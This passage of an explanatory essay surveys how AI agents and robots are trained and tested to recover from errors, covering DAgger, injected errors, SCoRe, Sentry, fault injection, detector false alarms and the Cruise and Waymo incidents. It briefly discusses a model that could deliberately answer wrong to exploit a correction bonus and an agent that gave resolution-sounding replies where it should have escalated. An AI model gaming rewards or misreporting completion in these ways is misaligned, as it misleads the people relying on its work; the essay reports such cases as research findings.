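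The training also includes fewer of the student's own failures than readers might expect from the name DAgger. The teacher's share of turns never drops below 60%, so the chance that the student takes five given turns in a row is at most about 1%, and its errors have little opportunity to compound. DAgger's original guarantee doesn't cover this version because it requires the expert's average share to approach zero. The researchers also discarded runs that ended without a valid patch, which probably removed some of the worst failure states.

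Lauffer and colleagues had earlier used a similar method in which the student starts a task and the teacher finishes it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher took over and fixed it. They kept only runs that passed all tests and trained only on the teacher's part. After training on 961 of these runs and 961 ordinary teacher runs, the 32B student solved 23 more of the 500 tasks than it did after training on 2,000 ordinary runs. With their best mixture, the student solved 40.0% of the tasks, but when they also trained on the student's part of each run, it solved 31.8%, hardly better than before training.

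Agents sometimes passed the tests despite behaving poorly, such as by reading the same files repeatedly and still fixing an easy bug. Such runs made up less than 4% of the 32B student model's training data, but leaving them in lowered its success rate by 3.6 percentage points.

### Why recorded corrections can fail

It would be easier to insert errors into good transcripts and train a model to correct them, much as ALVINN's developers shifted road images. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models on four-digit multiplication and tiny Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one or more wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

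The models learned to detect inserted errors but often missed natural ones. On Sudoku, one model recognized 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of errors that came from a model trained on clean examples. On multiplication, the same model recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, often repeating the original mistake after flagging it.

The inserted errors were realistic. For each model, more than 95% of a sample of natural multiplication errors also appeared among 10,000 artificial versions of the same step. But an artificial error often falls on a step the model would have done correctly, whereas a natural one falls where the model's own calculation goes wrong. A model that can correct an inserted error may therefore fail to correct an identical one of its own, because it may redo the calculation and get the same wrong answer.

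Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem with a much larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered mathematics problems and could then revise each answer, without being told whether it was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on the second attempt because the model corrected fewer answers than it made wrong. After fine-tuning on recorded pairs of wrong and right answers, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points between attempts. As that training continued, the model got better at correcting the recorded answers but worse at correcting its own.

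Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own errors, but a simple version also failed to teach correction. The model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which can earn the same reward on the training problems as improving its second attempt.

Their method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while a penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to fix. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

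$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is preferably greater than 1. The bonus adds α to the reward when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, and subtracts α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. A model could in principle exploit this bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%. Second-attempt accuracy rose to 64.4%.

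The change between attempts thus improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Only 1.2 of those points came from correcting more wrong answers, while the other 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On a set of programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from corrections. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

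### What reinforcement learning changes in agents

Agents often get a sign that something went wrong, such as an error message, which makes correction easier than in SCoRe's tests. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4B model before and after reinforcement learning by giving both versions identical histories. The tests used programming tasks and FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a frozen grid without falling through a hole.

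In ordinary states, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of the programming cases and 42.8% of the FrozenLake cases. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, respectively. It also finished more tasks from those error states, succeeding in 38.5% against 22.9% in programming and 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake.

This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning improves recovery itself. However, the errors were artificial, and given Wu and colleagues' results, the advantage may be smaller after natural errors.

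During training on the programming tasks, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, but the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. This makes sense if the reward depends only on the outcome, because the agent then loses no reward for a mistake it repairs in time. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. Varying the number of turns during training reduced the problem.

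Training can also target errors directly. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that turns each failed tool call into a new exercise. The method adds a simulated diagnostic message to the failed call and has the current model try several continuations, so the model practices starting from the failure. On a tool-use benchmark, this raised an 8B model's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. Because the exercises come from the current model's errors, they don't go out of date as a fixed set of corrections would.

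### Help while the agent is working

Sentry leaves the model's weights alone and gives it advice only after a failure. In Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, the system works as follows:

1. It checks each action and the agent's last five steps. If an action has an invalid format, the agent has to rewrite it.
2. If the agent is stuck or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, Sentry diagnoses the failure and retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries of a similar kind.
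3. The agent receives these lessons as guidance for its next step.
4. Sentry reviews the next ten steps. If the agent has recovered, it stores a new lesson. It doesn't see the task's final score.

With a 9B model as the agent, Sentry beat four other systems that intervene during a run.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Best other system | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
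| AppWorld, checks passed | 25.59% | 27.56% | 38.53% |
| SWE-bench Lite, tasks solved | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay, share of steps completed | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.736 |

The SWE-bench Lite result covers only 50 tasks, so the gain over the agent alone is about five tasks. A more direct test used 200 moments at which Sentry was about to give advice and continued each run both with and without that advice. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with advice and 33.5% without. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25.

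When the agent received lessons mattered as much as what they said. On WebShop, a simulated online store, keeping all the lessons permanently in the agent's input lowered the reward from 0.364 to 0.296. The same problem appeared in another system, where an agent with stored advice for failed searches found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Intervening without first checking for a failure reduced the WebShop reward to 0.136, lower than the agent earned alone.

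Sentry did worst when agents got stuck in long coding tasks. By its own judgment, only 34.0% of these failures were resolved. Human annotators agreed with 81.8% of Sentry's recovery judgments, so some stored lessons probably come from recoveries that didn't happen. Sentry also used the same model to act, detect failures and judge recoveries, so if the model doesn't recognize that a tool's answer is wrong, Sentry may miss the failure too.

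### Failures missing from the practice environments

All these methods learn mainly from errors that are common and do little harm in their training environments. As with robots, a rare fault may never occur in the practice runs. In the DAgger experiments with coding agents, the filter would also have removed any run in which such a fault prevented a valid patch. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a way to build new training tasks from an agent's failed runs, but the failure still has to happen first.

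Coding agents usually practice on disposable copies of a repository, so deleting the wrong file at worst makes the run fail. Reinforcement learning can then favor trying something and fixing it later. Zhu and colleagues warn that this prepares agents poorly for financial or database operations, where a single bad step may be irreversible.

Sentry can't accumulate lessons about such cases either, because it stores a lesson only after a successful recovery. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the best it can do is stop and tell someone. To train this response, a developer would have to simulate the loss and reward the agent for stopping.

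## Judging recovery behavior that has never been exercised

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's order database to a new server overnight. It plans to copy the orders, check that both servers hold the same number, and switch the shop to the new server. If the new server starts losing orders, the plan's contingency branch is to switch back to the old one and call an engineer. A reviewer reads and approves the plan. The agent has completed hundreds of these moves but has never run the contingency branch.

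### What approval of the branch establishes

A reviewer who approves the written steps considers them sensible for the failure described and authorizes the agent to take them. A careful reviewer can also check that the old server will still be running and that the agent has permission to switch back.

A learned agent receives the recovery branch as text in its input, so reading the branch doesn't reveal most of what the agent will do, as it would with ordinary code. The model has to detect the lost orders, match them to the failure described in the branch, and carry out the written steps instead of whatever its training makes more likely. Hundreds of successful moves are weak evidence that it will, because none of them involved lost orders.

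The state may also differ from the one the reviewer imagined. If customers have placed 300 orders since the switch, going back to the old server loses those orders unless the agent copies them first. The approved branch doesn't include copying them, so the agent must either improvise a step that nobody approved or follow the branch and lose the orders.

The tool-failure tests by Zhu and colleagues give some idea of how much written instructions help. The table shows recovery rates, averaged over nine models, when the instructions warned of tool failures and outlined how to recover.

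| | Tool returns an error message | Tool silently returns bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent fault | 38% | 18% |

These instructions were general, and a branch written for one particular failure may work better. Still, the agents often had a suitable procedure in their input and did not recover.

### Why the overall success rate hides the problem

Suppose 1 run in 200 reaches the failure state. One agent recovers from it 95% of the time and another 40% of the time, and they are otherwise identical. Their overall success rates differ by

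$$\frac{0.95-0.40}{200}=0.00275$$

or 0.275 percentage points. If the agents complete about 90% of their tasks, the success rate measured on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test can't tell them apart. On average, only 2.5 of the 500 tasks reach the failure state, and there is an 8% chance that none does. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from overall success, a developer would need roughly 185,000 runs of each agent. About 15 runs of each would be enough if they all started in the failure state.

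The difference between the two agents matters more in use. In 100,000 runs, about 500 reach the failure state. The better agent fails to recover in 25 of them and the worse one in 300.

A developer may instead want to show, with 95% confidence, that recovery fails less than 5% of the time. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 59, so the developer needs 59 straight successes. Collecting them from ordinary runs would take about 11,800 runs, compared with 59 runs started in the failure state. Stricter requirements cost more:

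| Recovery must fail less than | Straight successes needed | Ordinary runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1% of the time | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | 599,000 |

A single failure along the way raises the first requirement from 59 tests to 93.

The calculation covers only failures like the ones tested. If all 59 runs start from the same saved state, they show only how the agent handles that state. For the database, the tests should vary how many orders are missing, how long ago the switch happened and what else has changed since. Developers who also train from failure states need to keep some kinds of failure out of training and use them for testing. Forced starts don't show how often the failure occurs, so estimating the total risk requires ordinary runs or records from similar systems.

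### Producing the failure state

One way to create the failure state is fault injection, in which a program deliberately makes a component fail. In ToolMaze, a benchmark from Zhu and colleagues, each task specifies in advance where the fault occurs and what the tool returns, so every model faces the same fault. If several tools could do the same job, the fault applies to whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by happening to choose another.

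A program can also change what the agent does. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a test that intercepts the agent's first tool call and replaces one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent can notice the problem only from the result. *Aegis* (2025) turns successful runs of multi-agent systems into failed ones by removing the randomness from a run, then altering what one agent reads or replacing what it writes. Because the cause of the failure is known, it is easier to check whether the agents found it.

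Another option is replay, in which a program repeats recorded actions up to a chosen point and starts the test there, as Bang and colleagues did in ReTrace. This works only if the environment responds the same way each time, which a live website may not. For the order database, restoring saved copies of both servers would be more dependable.

A developer can also have the policy under test take over another policy's failed run. This supplies natural errors without waiting for the tested policy to make them, but they may be too easy to recover from. In the RoboRecover tests described earlier, robot policies recovered from their own failures far less often than other policies recovered from those same failures. A developer who tested only on other policies' failures could therefore overestimate how well a policy recovers from its own.

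### Injected errors and the agent's own

An injected outside fault can be almost identical to a real one, since a message that a service is unavailable looks the same whether a test program or a broken server sends it. An agent's own errors are harder to imitate, because they come from the same reasoning that the agent will use to look for them. Suppose a tester gives the agent a result for Manchester when its history shows that it asked about London. The agent can notice the mismatch. If the agent had confused the two cities itself, it would have asked about Manchester, and the result would match the request.

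Wu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of artificial and natural errors. They trained small models to correct inserted errors, then tested each model by cutting off a written solution just after its first error and letting the model continue. Some of these errors were artificial, and others were natural, made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The collapse on Sudoku described earlier also occurred on multiplication, where Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the artificial errors but 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the artificial errors but only 40% of the natural ones.

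These models had about a billion parameters and were trained on injected errors, so the gap may be smaller for an agent without such training. But a developer who trains and tests on injected errors would see the 99% and could easily miss the 40%.

A test that presents an error as somebody else's would tend to overestimate recovery, because models are worse at correcting errors in their own answers. Tsui measured this blind spot at 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller than the average for open models but still large.

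The mix of injected errors can also be unrealistic. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a benchmark for models that check agents' work, injects six types of fault equally often. When a language model handled 60 episodes without injected faults, automatic checks found problems in 13, all of the same type. The agent had stopped too early in cases it should have escalated. In seven of the 13, it looked up the order and then gave an answer that sounded like a resolution, a pattern the injector never produces. The checks couldn't detect two of the six types, so the natural errors may have been more varied.

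Fault injection is a reasonable way to test how an agent recovers from outside faults. For the agent's own errors, it is better to restart it from states saved during its failed runs, although this takes longer and the saved states need replacing after retraining.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent can't start a contingency branch if it doesn't notice the failure. If it notices 60% of failures and repairs 95% of those, it recovers from 57% of all failures. A test that tells the agent what has failed measures only the 95% repair rate.

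A separate detector can help, but when failures are rare, false alarms become a serious problem. On six real robot tasks, the detector in *Rewind-IL* caught 92% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2% of successful ones. FAIL-Detect, an earlier method, caught 91% but raised false alarms in 34%. If 1 run in 200 fails, 10,000 runs contain 50 failures. The *Rewind-IL* detector would catch 46 and raise 199 false alarms, so about four in five alarms would be false. FAIL-Detect would raise nearly 3,400 false alarms. About a third of the runs in the experiments failed, so false alarms looked much less troublesome than they would in a reliable system. The 92% is also a rough estimate, because each task had only a few failed runs.

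The alarm threshold strongly affects the detector's accuracy. The robot checks for failure 30 times a second, so a 20-second run has 600 chances of a false alarm. When the researchers set the threshold so that 5% of readings from successful calibration runs exceeded it, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag) was 0.51, barely better than chance. When only 0.1% of those readings exceeded the threshold, balanced accuracy rose to 0.95.

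How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm an unnecessary recovery does. A robot that returns to a checkpoint unnecessarily loses a few seconds, whereas an agent that switches the database back unnecessarily may lose orders.

Faults are also hard to detect in language-model agents. In the 60 episodes from *trajectory-judge*, a judge that read only the agent's reply flagged 11 of the 13 faulty episodes, but also 18 of the 47 that the automatic checks had passed. A judge that checked the agent's steps flagged only 4 of those 47, but caught just 6 of the 13 faulty ones. The same model was both agent and judge, so a different judge might do better.

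Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs, and a problem was flagged in 29 of them. The agent that had made the error, or the agent coordinating it, flagged the problem in 17 runs, a tool or checking step in 9, and another agent in 3. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed doubt but no agent followed up on it. They estimated that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs. They did not rerun the agents with such a judge, and failed runs can't show how many false alarms it would raise in successful ones.

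### Who should act next

Once something has detected the failure, the learned agent can continue, a fixed procedure can take over, or the agent can stop and ask for help.

The learned agent is the most flexible choice. It might recover correctly by copying the 300 new orders before switching back. But it is a poor choice if the belief that caused the failure still guides its actions. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, this was often the case after agents made new plans. Letting the agent continue makes most sense when its actions are reversible and it has done well in tests started from similar failures.

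A fixed recovery procedure is more predictable and easier to review than a flexible agent. *Rewind-IL*'s return to a checkpoint also worked with a second type of policy, raising success under an operator's interference from 20.0% to 71.7%. But the method doesn't check whether the scene is suitable before the policy tries again, a step its developers suggest adding. A fixed procedure does worse than a flexible agent when the detector misidentifies the failure or the surroundings differ from what its designer assumed.

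Stopping to ask for help works well if waiting is safe and somebody who understands the situation can answer quickly. It is the wrong choice when waiting causes harm, and it fails if the agent doesn't ask. In *trajectory-judge*, the agent mishandled all ten episodes in which the order had already been refunded and the agent should have escalated.

These choices can be combined. If the new server starts losing orders, a short script could stop the shop from accepting new ones, which limits the damage while an engineer decides whether to switch back. The shop loses sales in the meantime, so this works only if the engineer responds soon.

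### A fixed procedure that dragged a pedestrian

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows how a fixed procedure can make things worse. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. In the investigation report that Cruise (2024) made public, the engineering firm Exponent concluded that the driverless car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. The car's response after the collision caused a separate problem.

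The car hit the pedestrian at about 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.8 seconds later. It should have stayed stopped, but it set off again almost immediately and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's software chose its response according to where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors used to assess the impact could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The procedure for side impacts was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error led the software to reject the location. The car stopped for good only after a separate monitor detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

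Exponent describes the system that predicted other road users' movements as a deep-learning model. Before the collision, the car did not predict that the pedestrian might end up in its lane. The post-collision response appears to have been a set of designed rules that matched types of collision to stopping maneuvers. The public version of the analysis blacks out most details of how the car perceived its surroundings, so it is unclear whether a learned model produced the misleading position. The accident shows that a reasonable procedure can do serious harm when the diagnosis is wrong, but it is not an example of a learned recovery policy failing. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

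Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over 5 million miles. At the estimated rate, the chance of such a collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating similar situations. It then changed the software so that the car would have stayed where it was. Simulating a person lying close to the car might have exposed the same fault before the accident.

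### Too many requests for help

A power cut on December 20, 2025 left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many traffic lights dark, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from people before proceeding. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage also caused a spike in these requests. Waymo said the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

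Suppose 200 cars request confirmation at the same moment, and ten people can each answer one request every 30 seconds. The last car then waits ten minutes. If the same requests were spread over a day, almost no car would wait. A safety check that works for isolated failures can therefore fail when one outside fault affects many vehicles at once.

Stopped cars can also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, this happened with some robotaxis, so clearing the streets could require moving certain cars first. That may be difficult if the system and its remote helpers treat each car separately.

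Waymo describes the confirmation requests as a protocol it established, so people seem to have designed this part of the response. It is unclear how much learned models influence when a car sends a request. The cars handled most of the dark signals successfully, and Waymo's figures don't show how much of the congestion the cars caused. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo would strengthen its software for future outages.

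The Insurance Journal article also quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. A convincing test would go beyond one car at one dark signal and simulate the whole fleet requesting help at once, with blocked roads and no more people answering than the company would really have on duty.
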